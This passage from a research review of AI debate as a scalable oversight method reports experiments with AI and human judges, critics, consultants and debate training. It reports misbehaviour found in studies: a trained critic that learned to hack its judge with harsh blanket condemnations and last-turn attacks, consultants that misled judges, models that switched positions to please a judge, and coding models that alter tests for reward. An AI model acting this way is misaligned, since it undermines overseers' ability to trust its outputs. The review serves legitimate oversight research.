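Judges who could see the whole problem were about as accurate overall in debate as with a consultant, but they made different errors. They tended to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they rejected many more wrong answers and somewhat more right ones.

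Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. In open consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong. In open debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdict is correct 74% of the time in both cases. But 86% of the answers accepted in debate are right, compared with 80% in consultancy, which is the same share as before the check. Consultancy would be useless as a training reward here, because right and wrong answers would get the same average reward.

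### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues studied debate as a source of training rewards, using newer models and harder problems. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic, a copy of the same model, decides whether to agree. After two rounds of further arguments, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer has no critic.

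The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. The judge always came from the same model family as the debaters but solved fewer problems. The gap was largest for the Gemini pair, where the debater solved 62.5% of the puzzles and the judge 12.5%.

The table gives each checker's error rate, meaning the share of solutions it labelled incorrectly, and debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1.

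| Debater and judge | Task | Judge, solution only | Critic | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate | Macro-F1 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 22% | 11% | 20% | 12% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 24% | 9% | 19% | 8% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 37% | 22% | 30% | 19% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 17% | 20% | 18% | 17% | 1.4 points |
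| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 25% | 24% | 24% | 22% | −0.2 points |

The gains for the first three pairs are statistically significant. The first Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, so the gains across these pairs range from about 7 to 16 points. For the last two pairs, the size of the experiment makes a gain of more than 3 to 5 points unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

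Compared with consultancy, debate helped mainly by reducing false acceptances. The Claude pair shows how. Converted from percentages to counts, its results are:

| What Claude Opus 4.5 saw | Right solutions accepted, of 72 | Wrong solutions accepted, of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 47 | 19 |
| Solution and the proposer's defense | 69 | 33 |
| Solution and debate | 71 | 22 |

The proposer's defense made the judge more willing to accept any solution, right or wrong. Adding a critic removed most of the extra false acceptances, and the judge still accepted nearly all the right solutions. *J*, defined in the background section, doubled from 0.26 to 0.52, so a right solution's average advantage in reward over a wrong one would also have doubled. However, this judge accepted slightly more wrong solutions after a debate than when it saw only the solution. For the Gemini pair and the larger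 Qwen pair, debate led to fewer false acceptances than showing the judge the solution either alone or with the proposer's defense.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. For the three pairs that gained, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Leaving out the rebuttals cut the estimated cost per puzzle for the Claude pair from $1.55 to $0.76. Rebuttals could still be useful in training, which this experiment did not test.

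More computation alone did not explain debate's advantage. On code, the researchers gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own solution. This brought no clear improvement for the larger Qwen pair and made the smaller pair's judge worse.

### What the critic and the judge have to do

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is with the solution alone. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

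The error rates fit the condition on the critic. In the three pairs that gained, the critic made far fewer errors than the judge alone. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge or made more errors. All five models used as debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone isn't enough for a pair to gain.

The researchers had a Claude Opus model review transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. Among correct verdicts, the judges that benefited had checked 78% to 100% of the time, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge checked 67% to 82% of the time without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge also checked less often when there was a critic.

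One programming problem was to build a tree, a branching structure of linked points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. With three points, the lowest possible total is 5, but the proposed program also accepted totals of 3 and 4. A Qwen judge that saw only the solution worked through the examples in the question and passed the program. After the critic explained the minimum, the judge built a new test case and found the failure.

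The gpt-oss judge failed on a simpler problem. The critic correctly warned that the program gave a wrong result for an input of 0. The judge wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for 0, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Other evidence suggests that judges may not need to check the critic's claims. After a debate, the error rates of the three successful judges were close to those of their critics, so copying the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (the share of cases of a given kind that a checker identifies) of 0.88 when the critic was right but only 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They suspect that much of debate's benefit comes from the judge approving whatever the critic decides, despite instructions to check for itself.

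With only five pairs, the two conditions remain a hypothesis. Every pair that gained met both conditions, and the other pairs met neither, so the results can't show whether each condition is necessary. The pairs that gained were also the most capable, and no pair attempted both code and puzzles. A single AI model reviewed the judges' behavior, and no person had checked how reliable its labels were.

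### A better judge and a simpler prompt

The researchers reran the judging of the larger Qwen pair's code transcripts with a stronger judge, a simpler prompt, or both. The simpler prompt left out the original's instructions that the judge distrust the proposer's defense and trace an example itself. The table gives the judge's macro-F1.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
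| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points |

The last gain is too small to rule out chance. The simpler prompt raised consultancy scores but hardly changed debate scores. So about half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the small judge worse at consultancy, partly by encouraging it to overrule correct solutions. However, the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, perhaps partly because that judge produced more verdicts that the scoring program couldn't read.

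### Mathematics and unreliable labels

In June 2026, the researchers added competition mathematics, using the three pairs they had tested on code. These are the judges' macro-F1 scores:

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
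| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairs as successes because debate beat consultancy, which brings the total to five successes in eight combinations of models and task. But consultancy lowered every judge's score here. The gpt-oss judge did as well with only the solution as with a full debate, and the smallest Qwen judge did better with only the solution. Only the larger Qwen pair's results clearly support adding a critic.

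A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments worried that macro-F1 exaggerated debate's advantage, because consultancy makes judges agree more often and the measure penalizes one-sided verdicts. The researchers recalculated the results with *J*, which is zero for a judge that guesses at random, no matter how often it agrees. All five gains remained statistically significant.

Faulty labels can also reverse a result. In the same team's earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the false acceptance rate was 90% with debate and 30% when the judge saw only the solution. The researchers blame errors in the tasks and their tests. One task was to produce a series of dates that included both the first and last day, but its test required one date fewer, so programs that followed the instructions failed. An AI-assisted review found possible faults in 646 of the 1,140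 tasks. For the later experiments, the team chose problems with more reliable labels.

### What a fair comparison needs

Because a judge can score well just by agreeing with a model that is usually right, judge accuracy is a poor way to compare methods of oversight. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, instead measure how much a model gains by being honest. On each question, the model argues once for the true answer and once for the false one. Each time, the judge states a probability for the answer the model defended. The measure is

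agent score difference = log(*p*ₜ) − log(*p*𝒻),

where *p*ₜ is the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing the model argue for it, and *p*𝒻 is the probability it gives the false answer after hearing the model argue for that. If these are 80% and 60%, the difference is 0.29. A positive number means that honesty earns more than lying. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to 100%.

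This measure doesn't depend on how often current models lie, and it allows a fair comparison with a judge that gets no help. Without help, the model's score depends only on the judge's initial preference, so the difference shows how strongly the judge already favored the true answer.

Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some of the models advising the judge had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate did best. Compared with the judge alone, a single argument with no questions from the judge did no better, and consultancy did worse. The researchers suspect that talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The results apply to real deception only if a model told to defend a false answer behaves like one that has its own reasons to deceive.

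### When the gap in ability grows

Debate may become less reliable as the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge grows. *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested debate alongside the social deduction game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and wargames. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate at a given difference in Elo rating, but success fell in all four games as the supervised model grew stronger.

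Engels and colleagues studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Errors accumulate along the chain. If each of three checks works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three work only 73% of the time.

This is consistent with the finding that debate helps most when the critic is much better than the judge. That finding is about how much more accurate a judge is with a critic than without one, and this gain can grow even while the judge's final accuracy falls. Kenton and colleagues' results for their weakest judge suggest a limit, since a judge that can't follow the arguments doesn't benefit from better ones.

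The tasks may also be too easy to show where debate fails. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of solutions with annotated errors, criticizes some earlier oversight research for using grade-school mathematics and artificial problems that don't represent the hard work people will need to supervise. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) also examine debate's limits in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

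### Why the studies disagree

The table compares studies that used AI judges and did not train the debaters by debate. "Judge alone" means a judge given no arguments, though Elasky and colleagues still showed it the proposed solution.

| Study | What the judge sees | Consultant's answer | Debate against consultancy | Debate against judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Quotations from a hidden story | Assigned | Better | Better |
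| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, reading tasks | Quotations from a hidden article | Assigned | Better | Better for three of four judges |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, other tasks | Whole problem | Assigned | Better | Mixed |
| Sudhir and colleagues, 2025 | Whole problem | Both answers tested | Better | Better |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026, code and puzzles | Whole problem and a solution | Chosen by the consultant | Better for three of five pairs | Better for three of five pairs |
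| Elasky and colleagues, 2026, mathematics | Whole problem and a solution | Chosen by the consultant | Better for two of three pairs | Better for one of three pairs |

Whether the judge can see the source text explains much of the difference in results between tasks. Judges that can't see it usually do better with a debate than alone, but the results are mixed when judges have the whole problem.

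The choice of baseline explains why debate beats consultancy so often. Forcing consultants to defend wrong answers makes consultancy look worse, but consultants can still mislead judges when they choose which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues' consultants defended their own solutions and still led judges to accept more wrong ones, and in mathematics judges did better without a consultant.

The judge's ability also matters, and the evidence for this is the strongest because the researchers changed the judge but kept the same transcripts. With a stronger judge, debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. A small gap in ability between the judge and the debaters may also help explain the mixed results for AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

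These differences don't fully explain why Elasky and colleagues found larger gains than Kenton and colleagues did when the judge could see everything. The studies also differed in whether the opponent could agree. Kenton and colleagues required the second debater to disagree, so the judge couldn't use its disagreement to tell which answer was right. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree, so the judge could learn a stronger model's honest opinion. Neither study changed this rule while keeping the models and tasks the same. If most of the gain comes from the critic's opinion, it could disappear when the critic has a reason to mislead the judge.

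## Human judges of AI debates and their prior beliefs

In most of the debate experiments described so far, the judge began with no opinion about the answer. But people often have one, and it affects which arguments they find convincing.

Judges' average accuracy before and after a debate doesn't show how many of them the debate corrected and how many it misled. Suppose 50 of 100 judges start with the right answer and 60 end with it. The debate may have corrected 10 judges and misled none, or corrected 40 and misled 30. In the second case, most judges changed their answers, whether they started out right or wrong. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by recording each judge's answer before and after the debate.

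### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

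GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant, who had to defend a wrong answer about half the time. The model could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that supported false claims, but the judges could rely only on its arguments. The table shows how often the judges were right.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
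| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (*p* < 0.01). The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics, and the skeptics' gap could be due to chance (*p* = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate.

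Among mainstream judges, debate's whole advantage over consultancy was that it turned fewer right answers into wrong ones. This happened in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions, while each method corrected a wrong answer in about 15.5% of sessions. When a consultant arguing for a false position contradicted a mainstream judge who had been right, the judge gave up the right answer about 60% of the time.

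The comparison favors debate because the debate judges had more practice and were probably more careful, which may account for part of the 10-point gap. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the claims using personas based on the human participants' ages, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, these AI judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. Without a persona, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people.

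It isn't clear why the personas helped. They didn't bring GPT-4o's verdicts on debates closer to those of the real participants, which it matched 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. The debaters were also GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

### Unfamiliar technologies

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used ten technical topics that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes, rather than COVID-19, about which many people have firm views. The study collected one judgment from each of 507 people.

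Participants first chose between two general statements, which showed whether their general belief was right. For example, they chose whether humans have or have not developed aircraft that fly faster than sound. They then chose between two narrower statements. In this example, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the country funded research into such flights and gave up because they weren't viable. After three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose again.

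| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 |

Debate corrected nearly five people for each one it misled, and the gain was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests (*p* = 0.028). Consultancy misled about as many people as it corrected, yet it raised average confidence more (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale) than debate did (from 58 to 68).

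The size of debate's advantage is uncertain. After the debate, 53 of 92 people were right, which is not clearly better than guessing between two statements. The gain is large partly because this group happened to start below 50%. Final accuracy was about 9 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, but because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −6 to +24. Measured by change in accuracy instead, debate's lead is 19 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 36.

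After the debate, the share of people choosing the correct statement rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with a wrong general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with a correct general belief. Neither change is statistically significant by itself. Most people who started with a wrong general belief still chose the wrong statement.

In another condition, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 67%, so it is unclear whether the correction carried over.

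The choice of topics may also have helped the honest debater. In all ten, the true general position is that something exists, or that scientists have done it or are working on it. A debater defending the truth about supersonic flight could point to Concorde, while the opponent had to argue that no such aircraft worked reliably. A dispute about whether a treatment works may offer no example as decisive as Concorde.

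### Combining several people's verdicts

The researchers sorted existing judgments into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, then gave more weight to the votes of confident members. With this weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the study's highest human accuracy. With an ordinary majority vote, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Both gains are statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but weighting the votes added only two correct groups out of 72, too few to show that weighting helps.

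Verdicts were more often right when the judge was confident after the debate. Across the debates the researchers pooled, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those in which the judge was at least 75% confident.

Discussing a debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In groups that talked after reading a debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, although members became more confident. Among people who discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

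### AI judges that already know the answer

The results for AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* look worse than the human results, but most of the AI judges started with far more right answers. In one set of runs, the researchers just asked the models to judge. In another, half the time they told each model to hold the right general belief and half the time the wrong one, which lowered starting accuracy to about 50%.

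| Judge | No assigned belief | *p* | Assigned belief | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 0.068 | 52.3% → 50.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 0.044 | 51.5% → 52.5% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 1.0 | 53.8% → 60.9% | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 0.16 | 52.5% → 53.8% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 1.0 | 50.3% → 60.1% | < 0.001 |

High starting accuracy makes a decline more likely, as it does for models that revise their own work. The human judges abandoned 10.5% of their right answers and corrected 35% of their wrong ones. A judge that started at 85.3% accuracy and changed its answers at those rates would fall to about 81.5%. Starting accuracy alone could therefore explain more than half of Claude's decline, which is not statistically significant.

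Claude abandoned right answers as often as people did, but it corrected only 5 of its 28 wrong ones. GPT-5.2 did better than people on both measures, correcting 13 of 30 wrong answers and abandoning 2 of 168 right ones. Human and AI judges therefore differ less than the changes in accuracy suggest, although the correction rates for these two models are based on very few wrong answers.

The runs with assigned beliefs gave similar results. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro started at about 50% accuracy and gained 7 and 10 points, and no model in the table declined significantly. But a model that has been told what to believe may be playing a part. The models had instructions to answer from the assigned viewpoint, but also to change their minds if they met strong reasons. When GPT-5.2 was assigned the wrong belief, its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% after the debate, which looks more like commitment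 to a role than a response to evidence.

The clearest decline was in Gemma-3-4B, a small model with no assigned belief, whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% (*p* < 0.01). It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when that argument came second.

Panels of AI judges with assigned beliefs brought little improvement. Making three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agree on an answer lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (*p* = 0.022), because judges in the minority tended to give way whether or not they were right. Increasing panels from three judges to seven did not clearly change final accuracy. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (*p* = 0.006) in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, but the researchers varied the two together, so it's unclear which helped.

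### Arguments that exploit bias

Neither of these studies varied the debaters' style of argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) varied it in debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent person whom many readers had suspected. The judges, who hadn't read the story, saw six speeches in which each side presented facts, made its case and replied to the other.

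The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and replies in one of four ways, leaving the other side's unchanged:

- **Anchoring** used information the judge had already seen to frame what followed, since people tend to cling to their first impression.
- **Verbosity** made the speeches longer and added another supporting reason.
- **Fallacies** introduced bad reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
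- **Jargon** added technical or legal-sounding language with no extra substance.

The rewritten side was the truthful one in half of the rewritten debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so a side that would otherwise win half the time would win about 59% of the time. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant by itself.

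The effect may be smaller for ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none away from it.

Among the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive or opportunity. This doesn't show that telling judges to look for physical evidence would help, because such evidence may just have been a good guide in these four stories.

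Noticing the manipulation may also have helped. The 88 people who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may have been more likely to call a side biased once they had rejected it.

Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always spoke second in the other two, so differences between the stories could explain some or all of the gap.

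### Whether the findings conflict

These results are compatible with the gains in the two studies of prior beliefs, which compare people's answers before and after a debate. Liu and colleagues compare debates with and without manipulation. They found a weakness in debate, but nobody in their experiment judged a case without one, so their results can't show that people would judge better without debate. Their judges also had no prior beliefs about the fictional suspects.

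The weakness could still matter a great deal. If the 8.6-point shift applied to the debates about technology and only the dishonest side used the technique, accuracy would fall from 57.6% to about 49%, still above the 41.3% that people started with. In the COVID-19 debates, the same shift would reduce accuracy from 70.1% to 61.5%, slightly below where it started. Nobody has tested these combinations. The shifts might cancel out if both sides used the same techniques, but Liu and colleagues altered only one side at a time. They also told the models which techniques to use, so it is unknown whether models would learn them from winning debates.

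### Debaters that argue against their own view

Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. But a model that defends a false answer isn't lying if it believes the answer is true. So Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, measured what the debaters seemed to believe. They used 145 moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They treated a position as a model's belief if the model kept choosing it when they repeated and reworded the question.

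Four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, then argued both sides of each question before a weaker AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own position. But when GPT-5 compared a model's arguments for the two sides, it rated the ones against the model's own position as clearer and more relevant.

The judge's own views may explain this contradiction. When both debaters wrote at the same time, Haiku chose the same side of a question in an average of 84.5% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. If Haiku usually shared the debaters' views, they would win more often when defending their own position, even if they argued no better for it. Because the questions had no right answers, Carro and colleagues couldn't measure whether the debates made the judge more accurate.

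In some debates, the researchers also let a model choose its side beforehand and described a judge who was likely to disagree with it. The models often switched from their own position to the one the judge would prefer, but they rarely did so when they had no description of the judge.

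## Training models by debate

In nearly all the debates described so far, the verdict did not affect the debaters. The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues uses the verdict as a training reward, to teach the model which answers survive criticism. In a blog post about their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues say that after training they keep only the generator's first answer from the debate.

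When debate is used this way, success means that the generator's own answers improve, and the judge's accuracy matters only because it affects the reward. The critic doesn't have to be honest. Kenton and colleagues compare it to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible, whatever the truth, so that a solution earns a high reward only if it withstands the critic's arguments.

Researchers hope that more accurate rewards will also keep models from carrying bad habits from one task to another. For example, a coding model that earns rewards by altering the tests for its programs might learn that anything that raises the reward is acceptable. Debate can prevent this only if both sides try to win. Two models that already share a hidden aim could cooperate to fool the judge, so the researchers want to start debate training before a model has any such aim.

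### One training step

The 2026 experiment shows how a training step works:

1. The generator reasons privately about a problem and writes a solution.
2. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. A weaker judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and the generator's reward *r* is the share of verdicts in its favor.
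4. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that solutions and critiques with high rewards become more likely. The judge stays the same.

If six of the eight verdicts favor the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. A single critique's reward is a poor measure of its quality, because even a good critique will usually fail against a correct solution. The researchers therefore sample several responses to the same earlier turns of the debate. Suppose the critic writes four critiques of one solution, and the generator wins 8, 6, 6 and 0 of the eight verdicts, respectively. The critic's rewards are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, which average 0.375. An algorithm that compares each reward with the average will make critiques like the fourth more likely and critiques like the first three less likely.

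### Preference training on hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, reported the first success with this method. The debates were about stories that the judge could not see. The debaters were copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, which was first trained to imitate earlier debates by people and by GPT-4. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, further trained on human verdicts because the ordinary version agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

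Instead of full reinforcement learning, they used preference training, which compares two versions of a text and makes the better one more likely. On each of a debater's turns, they sampled two speeches and continued the debate from both. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in that debater at the end. Training then taught the model to prefer the first speech to the second with probability

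1 / (1 + *e*^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two rewards. If they are 0.7 and 0.5, the target is 80%. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, it is over 99%. Standard preference training records only which speech was better, so it would treat these two cases alike. Neither version needs the correct answers.

The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against versions saved at other points in training, compared with 31% for the version that had only imitated transcripts. When each version debated a copy of itself on 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the imitator (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Training also made consultants more persuasive, raising the share of their answers that the judge accepted from 36% to 50%, but the judge's accuracy in consultancy did not clearly change.

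After preference training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before. Trained consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in their second speeches repeated quotations from their first. The debaters' skills also carried over to GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge. Across versions of the debaters, success with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98 with success with the training judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so some of what they learned probably worked only on the judge used in training.

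Arnesen, Rein and Michael also tested why debate did better than consultancy. These are the judge's average accuracies over all the saved versions:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, read separately, with the judge's probabilities averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, read together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Averaging helps because it corrects for a judge that is too trusting. Suppose the judge assigns the right answer a probability of 80% after reading the consultant who argues for it, but only 40% after reading the consultant who argues for the wrong answer. The second verdict is wrong, but the average is 60%, so the combined verdict is correct.

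The judge was nine points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant. Reading consultants for both sides together closed seven of those nine points, even though the consultants never saw each other's arguments. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-turn debates. Refutation, which Irving and colleagues had expected to make debate work, seems to have contributed little. The main benefit came from seeing evidence for both sides.

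The researchers assigned the answers, so this experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better ones. Testing that requires the generator to choose its own answer.

### Imitating training by selection

Training large models by reinforcement learning is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment published a substitute method in 2026. The researchers sampled many solutions and critiques, then favored those that did best with the judge.

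The study used 28 questions, of which ten were programming problems and the rest were ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without private reasoning, wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or about 52,500 texts per question, at a cost of roughly $500. The main judge, the weaker Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no" when asked if a solution was correct, and the probability of "yes" was used as the score.

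This is best-of-*n* selection, with *n* solutions drawn at random from the 50. If *k* is a solution's rank among the 50, counted from the lowest score, its probability of winning is

(*k*/50)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/50)ⁿ.

The top solution wins 2% of the time when *n* is 1, 18% when *n* is 10 and 33% when *n* is 20. A larger *n* simulates longer training, and it can be set separately for the generator and the critic.

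On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the share that the judge accepted but lowered the share that were correct. The same selection raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critic prevented the decline in programming and raised accuracy on the proofs. Adding rebuttals further raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Giving the generator more room to think worked better than debate on the proofs but worse on the other two tasks.

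Selecting the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference overall, although 28 questions are too few to rule out a small effect. It did help on five of the ten programming problems, where a better critic could find an input that made the program fail.

One of these problems is to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network with several arms joined at a center. The model's program used a formula guessed from the example in the question. For a center with two neighboring points, the formula gives 6. A weak critique checked this case but also miscalculated the value as 6, which left the judge 59% confident in the program. The strongest critique put the value at 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The program was wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict, but because of a false calculation. The correct value is 5, since the first move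 reaches one of the points and reaching the other takes four more moves on average.

A follow-up analysis suggested that extra critiques help mainly by averaging out noise in the judge's scores. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Selection can only choose among outputs the model already produces, whereas reinforcement learning can make any model, including a critic, use a once-rare trick regularly.

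### A critic that learned to mislead the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a generator and a critic, both copies of Qwen3-30B. Kenton and colleagues describe the experiment as concurrent with their own. The generator wrote solutions to the harder problems in the MATH dataset, the critic criticized them, and Llama 3.1 8B judged them. The shorter version of the debate ended after one critique, while the longer version added a reply from the generator and a final response from the critic.

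The share of correct solutions rose during every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the true labels. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, all the methods did about equally well. Each method was run with only one random seed, so the ranking could be due to chance. The researchers also put more work into the prompts for debate than into the prompts for training without a critic.

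Meanwhile, the Llama judge got much worse. After about 50 steps of training on the longer debates, it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emotional language, for example by insisting that the solution was not a complete proof. In the longer debates, it often agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The stronger judge followed the same pattern more slowly.

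This is judge hacking by the critic. The rules encouraged it because the critic spoke last and earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

The generator can still learn from a judge that rejects most correct solutions, as long as the judge rejects wrong ones even more often. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and later accepts 15% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. *J*, the average difference in reward defined in the background section, falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Learning slows, but correct solutions still earn more on average, which may be why the solutions kept improving. The generator would stop learning if the critic won every debate.

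### Debate compared with AI feedback alone

Kenton and colleagues tested debate training on more capable models and in more runs. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge.

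In the RLAIF baseline, the judge read only the solution, while in debate it also read one critique. The researchers also tested a third reward, based on the answer key, to show roughly how much the model could learn with perfect grading. In the other runs, they used the key only to measure results.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution (RLAIF) | 3 | 72.6% |
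| Judge reads the solution and a critique (debate) | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7,

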